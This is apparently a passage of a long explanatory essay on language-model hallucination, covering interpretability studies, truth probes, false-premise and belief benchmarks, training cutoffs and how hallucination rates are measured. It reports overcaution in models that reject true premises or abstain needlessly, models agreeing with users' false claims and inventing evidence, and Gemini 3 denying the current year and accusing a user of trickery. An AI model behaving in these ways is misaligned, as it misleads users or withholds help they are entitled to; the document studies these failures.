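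Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how recognising a name affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. When a user asks a question, features that favour declining are active by default, but features for familiar names switch them off. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model recognised the name and answered "basketball". When the name was Michael Batkin, which was unfamiliar, the default features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model stated that Batkin played chess.

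This arrangement fails if the model recognises a name but does not know the fact in question. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The error seems to have happened like this:

1. Karpathy's name activated the features for familiar names.
2. Those features switched off the default to decline, although the model had not recalled any paper of his.
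3. With the default off, the model continued with a probable title, and the famous papers in his field were strong candidates.

The switch responds to the person rather than to the particular fact the question asks about. Something similar could happen with the 2023 Nobel Prize. The prize and the leading novelists are familiar to a model whose training text ended that summer, so nothing in the question would be unfamiliar. Neither study tested that case. Anthropic's researchers also report that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

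### Why models answer unanswerable questions

A model may contain a signal that it doesn't know the answer and still give one. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. They used three sets of questions, each mixing answerable and unanswerable ones. Some unanswerable questions have no definite answer, some come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and some need several documents, one of which is missing.

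The researchers measured each model's leaning just before it produced its first token. Their margin compares the scores that determine each token's probability:

Δ = (highest score of a token that begins an answer) − (highest score of a token that begins an abstention).

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models did register a difference between the two. But Δ still favoured answering on 11% of the unanswerable questions in the best model and 41% in the worst.

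Each component of the network adds its output to a running total, which means that the margin is also a sum:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v₁ to v_K are the contributions of the K components, and κ covers a few remaining terms. Suppose the early components contribute +6 and the later ones −4 (invented figures). The margin is then +2, so the model answers even though the later components give a substantial signal against answering.

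Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component to find the ones that matter. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open every gate and, separately, to close every gate. They call the components whose gates resisted the commit-abstain circuit, which contained about 5% of all components in the typical model. The components that promote answering tended to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstaining, whose effect was often too weak to reverse the margin.

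The researchers then strengthened each group of components up to threefold. They also trained a small separate classifier to read the circuit and decide whether the model should answer. The table shows the average error rates.

| | Answered an unanswerable question | Abstained on an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Abstaining components strengthened | 19.7% | 41.5% |
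| Answering components strengthened | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Separate classifier decides | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

The 24.5% is calculated from the classifier's overall accuracy of 81.4%. The calculation assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which fits the figures for the unchanged models.

Strengthening the abstaining components cut unsupported answers by a third but added almost as many needless abstentions. The models abstained more often but did not get better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Some unsupported answers remained even when the researchers multiplied these components by 1,000.

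The classifier did better on both counts, so the components carry information that is lost when the network adds them up. It reduced needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5 and unsupported answers by much less. A similar classifier that used the same number of components from outside the circuit was no more accurate than the models' own margin.

When the researchers removed the answering components, more decisions changed from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), which does not fit a simple contest between two groups of components. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the answering components also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. The study leaves out wrong answers to questions that have answers, so it does not explain the answer "Murakami".

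### Truth, popularity or confidence?

A probe may detect what people commonly say rather than what is true. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they say that their results cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed". Testing a probe on false but widely believed claims, such as that Freud said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar", would help separate the two. Some probes score well on *TruthfulQA*, but a probe trained on its misconceptions can learn that the popular answer is usually wrong. A stronger test would be to train the probe on ordinary facts and then apply it to misconceptions.

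A probe might instead detect the model's confidence. *PARALLAX* found that the probabilities of the tokens in an answer hardly distinguished hallucinated answers from well-founded ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 on *TruthfulQA* and 0.51 on a retrieval test. A probe that works must be using something else, but that could still be a signal that the model has recalled something, correct or not. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) cites a paper by Cheang and colleagues whose title makes this objection, that internal states "mainly reflect knowledge recall rather than truthfulness". If that is right, a probe should have most trouble with errors like "Murakami", which rest on strong, genuine associations between a novelist and literary prizes.

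*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that its probes also detected false details in text that other models had written. The model reading that text had not guessed at those details, so the probes must be responding at least partly to the text's content, not only to an internal sign of guessing. The paper concludes that the probes mostly capture features of factuality that do not depend on which model wrote the text.

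Even if a model has an internal signal that tracks truth, the signal may come too late to prevent a false statement. Azaria and Mitchell describe a model that has begun a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", which leaves few true endings. GPT-4 completed the sentence with "dwarf planet in our solar system", but Pluto is the second largest. If the signal appears only when the sentence is finished, the user has already seen the false statement. A model that writes out its reasoning first has a chance to use the signal before it answers.

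### What is left of the charge

The experiments undermine the argument that models are indifferent to truth because developers trained them to predict text. In learning to predict text, the models came to register something that correlates with truth for many simple statements. They also register whether a name is familiar and, less reliably, whether a question can be answered. Researchers changed the models' answers by altering these signals, so the signals affect what models do. Fayyad's claim that models do not know a correct sequence from an error is therefore too strong.

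A narrower criticism still holds, because models' signals of whether a statement is true are unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of statement, and a model can register that it lacks an answer and give one anyway. If Kalai and colleagues are right about incentives, post-training may even teach models to do this. No experiment has shown that models generally choose an answer because it is true.

Hicks and colleagues could reply that their argument was about intentions, and that no pattern of activations proves that a model intends to tell the truth. That reply would protect their conclusion but make it uninformative, because a model without intentions would produce soft bullshit even if it never stated a falsehood. The label would then give users no reason to trust one model less than another.

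## False premises, users' beliefs and outdated knowledge

A model may answer wrongly because the question assumes something false, the user states a mistaken belief, or the training text describes a situation that has since changed. To answer well, the model has to distinguish how things are from how the user or the training text describes them.

### Questions that assume something false

The question "Why did Haruki Murakami win the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?" assumes that he won. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition. Every direct answer, whether "for his novels" or "for his short stories", implies that he won. Someone who knows that Jon Fosse won the prize that year has to reject the question instead of answering it.

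Text prediction favours answering a question directly over correcting its premise. People seldom ask why something happened unless it did, so in training text a question that begins "Why did" is usually followed by a reason. Once a model has begun its reply with "He won for", the likely next tokens complete the reason rather than correct the mistake. People make a similar error when they answer the question about Moses and the ark without noticing that it should name Noah.

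*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models handle some earlier false-premise questions easily, and argues for testing them on subtler ones. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asks models about things that do not exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Some of their questions leave open whether the thing exists, while others presuppose that it does. They counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates for four of the 23 models they tested, on about 1,000 invented terms.

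| Model | Does X exist? | What does X mean? | When did X originate? | Where was X discovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely said that an invented term existed, but it explained the meaning of two in five. It must often have explained terms that it would not have said existed. Llama 3.1 8B almost never made up a date or place for an invented name, but the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

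The rates for questions about meaning may overstate how often models invent answers. For example, levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader can work out what a doctor would mean by the invented term "levamisole dermatitis". The dates and places are better evidence of invention, because they can't be inferred from the name. The results probably also apply to obscure things that do exist. Across models and question types, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.78 with abstention on rare real names, but only at 0.31 with abstention on common ones.

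### Stronger wording and longer reasoning

A user can also assert a false claim more or less forcefully. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models with five requests for each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. The mildest request is a neutral question. The second expresses a tentative belief in the claim, and the third treats evidence for it as established. The fourth asks for an article supporting the claim, and the fifth demands one with citations. A language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim.

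With reasoning switched on, the six models tested failed to dispute between 26% and 42% of the false claims on average, and between 37% and 70% at the strongest level of presupposition. The averages include neutral questions, which contain no presupposition, so they understate the failure rate for questions that do. The strongest requests measure something slightly different, since a user who demands an article supporting a claim has asked for one-sided writing.

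Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. To find out why it did not help more, Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported false claims. In 57% of them, the model's written reasoning expressed uncertainty. In most of those cases, the model then made a small factual error while assembling evidence and based the rest of its argument on that error. About 12% of the 240 responses contained invented evidence, nearly always when the user had asked for an article. The researchers suggest that models treat agreement as what the user wants, and that training them to reach a single final answer makes them less likely to recheck the premise.

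Developers can train models to reject false premises more often. *BullshitBench*, a test by Peter Gostev on the model-ranking site Arena, has 100 questions that combine real technical terms into nonsense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, clearly rejecting 91% of them, compared with 43% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each rejected 48%, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 2%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and some very large models did badly, so Arena attributes the differences to training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three judges, though the judges agreed about 80% of the time.

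### The cost of checking every premise

*BullshitBench* contains no sensible questions, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested models on questions with true presuppositions as well as false ones. They compared several methods of making a model more careful, such as having it list a question's presuppositions and check each one before answering. On four sets of questions, the methods that caught more false presuppositions generally also rejected more true ones.

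Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the checking step, in which models tended to reject presuppositions they could not confirm. Gemini 3 Flash with web search did best on true presuppositions. On questions built from a database of facts, it rejected 93.7% of the false presuppositions and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

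The balance depends on how often real questions contain a false presupposition. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found that about 13 contained one. If each question had a single presupposition and Gemini did as well as it did on the database questions, it would catch 12 of the 13 false presuppositions but wrongly challenge about 21 of the 87 sound questions. Asking the model the question with no special checking did best on a score that reflects this mix.

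That score treats both errors as equally bad. A patient who asks how to prepare for a treatment that does not work may be harmed far more by an answer that accepts the premise than by an unnecessary objection. Wang and colleagues also expect false presuppositions to be more common in medicine and law, where most people asking questions know little about the subject.

### Acknowledging a false belief

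Disputing a false claim is sometimes the wrong response. Suppose a user tells a model that they believe people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction the user believes people use. The correct answer is 10%, although the belief is a myth. The data scientist James Zou gives this example in Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), and reports that ChatGPT explains that the belief is a myth instead of acknowledging that the user holds it.

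Zou, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues studied this failure in an article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. They began with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half true and half made false by changing a detail. They put each sentence into 13 kinds of question, which made 13,000 questions, and tested 24 models. Some questions were about whether the sentence is true, others about whether a speaker or a third person believes it, and others about knowledge, including nested cases such as what James knows about what Mary knows. The difference between belief and knowledge matters because a person can believe something false but cannot know it.

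Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that newer models (GPT-4o of May 2024 and those released after it) were on average about 91% accurate at judging whether a sentence was true. But when the user stated a belief in the first person, they were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. Dolan's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and that of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

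The models did much better when someone other than the user held the belief. Newer ones correctly attributed 95% of false beliefs to people such as "Mary", compared with 62.6% to the user. They could therefore represent a false belief, but often failed to do so when the user held it. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs also fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe". This drop is weaker evidence of confusion, because "really" can suggest that the user has doubts, and a person might also hesitate.

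A model that replies only that the 10% figure is a myth says nothing false about the brain, but it fails to answer the question. If it replies "No, you don't believe that", it makes a false claim about the user that contradicts the context, which Huang and colleagues would class as a faithfulness hallucination. The study's accuracy figures do not separate the two kinds of reply.

### Why models check the fact instead

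Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated one of these tasks with ten newer models whose weights are public, including four from the Qwen 3.5 family. Each question states a belief, asks whether the user holds it, and offers "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable" as answers. The correct answer is always "Yes". When the statement used "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones, so the problem persists. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

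They also tried 17 other expressions. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the gap reversed, and the models did 14 points better on false claims. The words "believe" and "think" may themselves hint at a mistake. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that both people and models were more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to a character when the text used a verb like "thinks". That cannot be the whole explanation here, because "I am certain" expresses no doubt and produced almost as large a gap as "I vaguely remember".

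Nguyen and Salim's explanation is that models answer whether the claim is true instead of the question they were asked. In 43% of a sample of written responses, the models mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, they were right in 25.1% of those responses and 75.8% of the rest. To test whether checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that required, permitted or forbade it. The table shows accuracy on false claims.

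| The user's wording | No instruction | Checking required | Checking permitted | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

The results suggest that the models could do the task once the prompt made clear what it was. But "Yes" is always the right answer, so an instruction that merely made a model more agreeable would also raise its score. Nguyen and Salim checked for such a bias only in a separate experiment, which altered the models' calculations instead of their instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, they weakened the influence of the claim's tokens on the answer, which raised accuracy on users' false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the model was asked whether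 the same claims were true, its accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%, so a general bias towards "Yes" does not explain that gain. Such a bias could still explain part of the gain from forbidding checks. Weakening the claim's influence had little or no effect on most of the other models.

Instructing a general assistant never to check facts would be a poor remedy, since it could also suppress useful corrections. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the researcher Carlos Carrasco-Farré recommends acknowledging the belief before correcting it. A reply such as "You said that you believe people use 10% of their brains, but that is a myth" does both. Models could not give such a reply in the multiple-choice test, so the test may exaggerate how badly they would do in conversation.

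### When the training text ends

A model's training cutoff is the date its training text ends. Developers release the model months later, and people keep using it after that. Its answers may therefore have been correct at the cutoff but be wrong now. For example, a model that says the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo would have been right until the Paris Games in 2024.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured when models' knowledge ends. They wrote 1,713 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week, and kept only questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question was about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They told each model not to speculate and to reply "I don't know" if it did not know. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched the scores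 for sudden drops.

The drops show that a single cutoff date can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 for events after February 2023, and to 0.05 after December 2024. Its developer gives the cutoff as January 2025, so the model's knowledge began to decline almost two years before the official date. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer may have added later text selectively. Models also report their own cutoffs unreliably. Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the test indicated.

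Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after the last drop, Grok-4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B 13%. GPT-OSS-120B scored an average of 0.19 on these events, so it must have answered many of the questions wrongly. Claude's results show that training can make a model abstain on most questions about recent events, at least when the prompt invites it to.

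Outdated knowledge is harder to notice when the question does not mention a date. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed attention. The model based its guidance on older, less protective American thresholds. It did not mention that the European Union had set its limit at this level in February 2024, or that the model's own information might be old.

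### The model's present year

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that putting today's date in the system prompt, an obvious remedy, changes only part of a model's behaviour. They measured which year a model treats as current in two ways. They asked it for the year, and they gave it the words "In 1960 there", varying the year, to see which verb it predicted next. "Was" implies that the year is past, and "is" or "will" that it is present or future. The model's implied present is the year at which the past tense stops being the more likely choice.

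In 13 models fresh from pretraining, the current year implied by the model's choice of verbs was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. Models learned to state the current year only in post-training. Naming a different year in the system prompt changed the stated year as intended in 94.6% of cases, but changed the implied year as intended in only 1.7%. Further training on text with altered dates moved the implied year to the target in only one of eight models. The stated and implied years also seem to depend on different calculations inside the network. A model can therefore state the right year and still favour verbs that place recent years in the future. The verb test does not measure how much this affects answers to ordinary questions.

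### Denials of real events

Some models have denied the present date. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 without internet access, a day before its release. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training text ran only through 2024, and that its replies denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of trickery. Once the model had internet access, it gave the correct date and apologised.

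A model can still doubt current news when it has search results. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* describes a test in which Gemini 3 Pro was asked who led the US Department of War. The prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and the model had search results from that year. In its reasoning, the model said the results suggested "alternate reality or satire", but it correctly answered Pete Hegseth. The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after long stretches of such reasoning.

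On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. ChatGPT, whose training text ended in September 2024, replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity also rejected the premise and suggested that the user had probably seen misinformation, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers therefore blame the earlier error on the system's failure to search, which they call a product defect.

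Without search, ChatGPT lacked the news, but that does not explain why it denied the event instead of saying that it had no information. *Wired*'s question presupposed a real event after the cutoff. A model without search cannot distinguish such a question from one with a false premise. The habit Wang and colleagues observed, of rejecting any premise the model cannot confirm, would produce this denial. Training a model to challenge false premises could therefore make it deny more real events, unless it also learns to allow for what may have happened since its cutoff.

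### Is an outdated answer a hallucination?

The definitions differ on whether an outdated answer is a hallucination, and some classify a denial differently from an outdated description. The table applies them to two replies ChatGPT could have given without searching on the morning of the capture.

| Standard | "Maduro is in power" | "The United States has not captured Maduro" |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: conflicts with the facts | yes | yes |
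| Bang and colleagues: inconsistent with the training data | no | probably |
| Farquhar and colleagues: wrong and arbitrary | only if the answer varies | only if the answer varies |
| Kim and colleagues: confident error | yes | yes |
| Liu and colleagues, with that day's news as the reference world | yes | yes |
| Liu and colleagues, with an encyclopedia from September 2024 | no | no |

Under Bang and colleagues' distinction, the first reply, the stale description, is like the Tokyo answer: a factual error and not a hallucination. The second reply, the denial, is a claim about what had happened by January 2026, which no text from before the cutoff can support. By the reasoning Bang and colleagues apply to the invented bookshop Storyhouse, the model should have abstained. The distinction is useful because the stale description calls for newer information, while the denial also calls for a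 model that can detect when a question goes beyond its information.

Perplexity's reply contained a true statement, that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025", and a false one, given without a date, that the United States had not captured him. CJR calls the answer technically accurate because of the dated statement, which is too generous if each claim is judged separately. A reply limited to the facts that Maduro was in power in September 2024 and that the model had no later information would not be a hallucination by any standard in the table.

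## How often models answer wrongly from memory

Developers and testing firms publish "hallucination rates" for models, mostly from closed-book tests with short factual questions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a rate of 2%. Within days, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported 51% for the same model. Both figures could be correct, because a rate depends on which questions the testers ask and what they divide the number of wrong answers by.

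### Correct, incorrect and not attempted

OpenAI released SimpleQA, the best-known test of this kind, in 2024. It has 4,326 short questions, each meant to have a single answer that does not change over time. A language model compares each reply with the stored answer and grades it as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the test included the question "Who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature?", "Jon Fosse" would be correct, "Haruki Murakami" incorrect and "I don't know" not attempted. The question writers looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so models probably make more errors on SimpleQA than on the questions most people ask.

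In 2025, Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions drawn from the original SimpleQA. They removed near-duplicates, corrected or dropped questions with faulty stored answers, and balanced the topics.

OpenAI summarises SimpleQA results with an F-score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right. In terms of counts,

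F = 2 × correct / (attempted + all questions).

An abstention doesn't count as an attempt, so it lowers the F-score less than a wrong answer does, but the penalty for guessing is still mild. One more attempt with a probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F whenever p is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 50% can expect to raise its score with any guess that has more than a one in four chance of being right. This is a weaker form of the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

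### The AA-Omniscience test

Artificial Analysis built a test to measure both what a model knows and whether it recognises what it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics.

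Artificial Analysis replaced this version with version 1.1 in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised any that were ambiguous or wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current test has 3,000 questions. According to the firm's methodology page, each model answers each question once, in its own words and without tools.

Version 1.1 has three main measures, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The net score gives one point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and gives nothing for an abstention, on a scale from −100 to 100. The third measure is

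hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. A rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise abstained or answered only in part. It does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false.

### Two invented models

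Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A knows more and usually guesses when it doesn't know. Model B knows less and usually abstains.

| | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 | |
| Wrong | 15 | 10 | |
| Not attempted | 5 | 50 | |
| Accuracy | 80% | 40% | A |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 15% | 10% | B |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 16% | 20% | A |
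| Hallucination rate | 75% | 17% | B |
| Net score | 65 | 30 | A |

Model A's hallucination rate is more than four times as high as Model B's, yet an answer from Model A is more likely to be true. This is possible because the hallucination rate measures what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. A user deciding whether to believe a model needs to know what share of the answers it gives are wrong.

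The best argument for the hallucination rate is that adding easy questions does not change it. If the tester added 100 questions that both models answered correctly, the share of all questions that Model A got wrong would halve to 7.5%, although its behaviour had not changed. Its hallucination rate would still be 75%, because correct answers count in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

The same property means that a model's hallucination rate can rise when the model learns more. Suppose Model B learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline and makes no new mistakes. It now has 70 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 abstentions, and its hallucination rate has doubled from 17% to 33%. The model abstains less often, so the same 10 errors make up a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

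Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points, Model A scores 80 − 15k and Model B scores 40 − 10k, so Model A is better as long as k is below 8. k is clearly below 8 for a pub quiz, but it may not be for a question about the dose of a drug.

The rate is also an imperfect measure of guessing, because some wrong answers come from learned misconceptions or failures of recall. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined, which assumes that the model lacked the answer.

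### Scores in autumn 2026

The table shows version 1.1 results for five leading models. "Effort" is a setting for how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026). The rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). The accuracy of Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the firm's leaderboard. The remaining figures are calculated from these results and the net scores.

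| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | maximum | 59% | at most 77% | at least 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | maximum | about 57% | 79% | about 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | maximum | 50% | at most 76% | at least 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | at most 68% | 4 to 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | at most 65% | 1 to 4 |

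Fable answered 79 of every 100 questions correctly, and its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it must have answered about 12 wrongly. It declined or partly answered the other 9. Its hallucination rate is the share of those 21 questions that it answered wrongly, which is 12/21, or about 57%. The other models on the leaderboard have net scores of 64 or less, which limits how accurate they can be. A model with accuracy C and hallucination rate h, both as fractions, has a net score of C − h(1 − C). For this to be no higher than 0.64, C can be at most (0.64 + h)/(1 + h). Carbon's hallucination rate is 0.11, so its accuracy is at most 0.75/1.11, or about 68%.

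Fable and Argon resemble Models A and B. Fable has the highest accuracy and the highest net score, but its hallucination rate is about 14 times Argon's. Out of 100 questions, Argon answers at most about 4 wrongly, but it also answers at least 14 fewer correctly than Fable. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy and the highest hallucination rate in the table.

A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since a program that always abstained would score 0%. Some very small models that know little have low rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, at 8%, and the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest on an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, at 1%.

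Small differences between rates can also be due to chance. Fable's rate is based only on the roughly 630 of 3,000 questions it did not answer correctly, so its margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, had a rate of 55%, but its four-point difference from Astra is too small to show that Sol guesses less.

### Different rates for the same model

News sites have published two hallucination rates for Gemini 4 Carbon. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, gives 11%. Voss's *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (2026) gives 4.2% and calls this the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly.

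The gap probably comes from the effort setting, because the leaderboard lists Carbon at medium effort with a rate of 4%, while the 11% is for high effort. A change in the test does not explain it, since Voss's figure is for version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis had already moved to that version when it published its results for Carbon. At high effort, more reasoning seems to have made the model attempt more of the questions it could not answer. It may also have turned some abstentions into right answers, which would raise the rate in the same way as Model B's new knowledge did. A published rate is therefore incomplete without both the effort setting and the test version.

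The two rates for GPT-6 Astra differ far more. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that OpenAI had changed its own hallucination rate for the model from 4.2% in the early afternoon to 2% by the evening. The same revision lowered the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. On AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured rates of 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort.

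Both companies' figures show a large improvement from one model to the next, but their rates for how often GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates" differ by a factor of 25. A reader who sees only one company's rate could conclude that the problem is almost solved or that little progress has been made.

### What has changed since 2025

OpenAI reported the 2025 SimpleQA errors of its reasoning models o4-mini and GPT-5-mini as shares of all questions, 75% and 26%. Artificial Analysis's formula divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not get right, which puts the two models further apart. By that formula, o4-mini's hallucination rate would be 99% (75/76) and GPT-5-mini's would be 33% (26/78).

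When Artificial Analysis introduced its test in November 2025, most models were closer to o4-mini. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, so the other 36 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. Gemini 3 Pro came first with a net score of 13. A year later, Fable scored 67 on a version of the test without the easiest questions.

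The table shows the model with the highest accuracy at each of three points in 2026. The first row is from an earlier leaderboard by Artificial Analysis. Wrong answers and hallucination rates are again calculated from accuracy and net score.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
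| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |

Wrong answers fell by two thirds, but the share of questions that the leading model declined or answered in part hardly changed, and between the two Claude models it did not change at all. These models became more reliable mainly because they could answer more questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong and so lowered their hallucination rates. The Gemini 4 models instead reached low error rates by declining most of the questions they could not answer.

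GPT-6 Astra's rate was 41 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. Artificial Analysis points out that some other models had reduced their rates only by losing accuracy. Jha and colleagues found the same trade-off in their training experiments, but GPT-6 Astra's results show that a developer can avoid it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% comes from version 1.1 and GPT-6 Astra's 51% from version 1, so the two figures don't show whether the newer model guesses more. Removing questions that every model answers correctly lowers accuracy without changing the hallucination rate, for the reason given above, but new and revised questions can raise or lower the rate.

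### Why a few errors make the other answers less useful

Of every 91 answers Fable gave, about 79 were right and 12 were wrong. The test uses deliberately hard questions, so most users will see a smaller share of errors. But they cannot tell which answers are wrong, because a wrong answer such as "Haruki Murakami" looks as plausible as the right one, "Jon Fosse".

A user who needs every answer to be right therefore has to check all 91 to find the 12 errors. If the model had marked 20 answers as doubtful, and those included all 12 errors, the user could check only those 20 and rely on the rest. Abstentions are useful for the same reason, because they show users which questions they still have to look up.

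Longer answers are more likely to contain a false claim. Suppose that 2% of a model's claims are false and that errors occur independently. The probability that an answer with 30 claims is entirely correct is then 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so nearly half of such answers contain at least one false claim. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that names the wrong winner of an award, for example, will go on to describe the wrong person's career. For the same overall error rate, clustering means that more answers are free of errors, but those with errors tend to have several.

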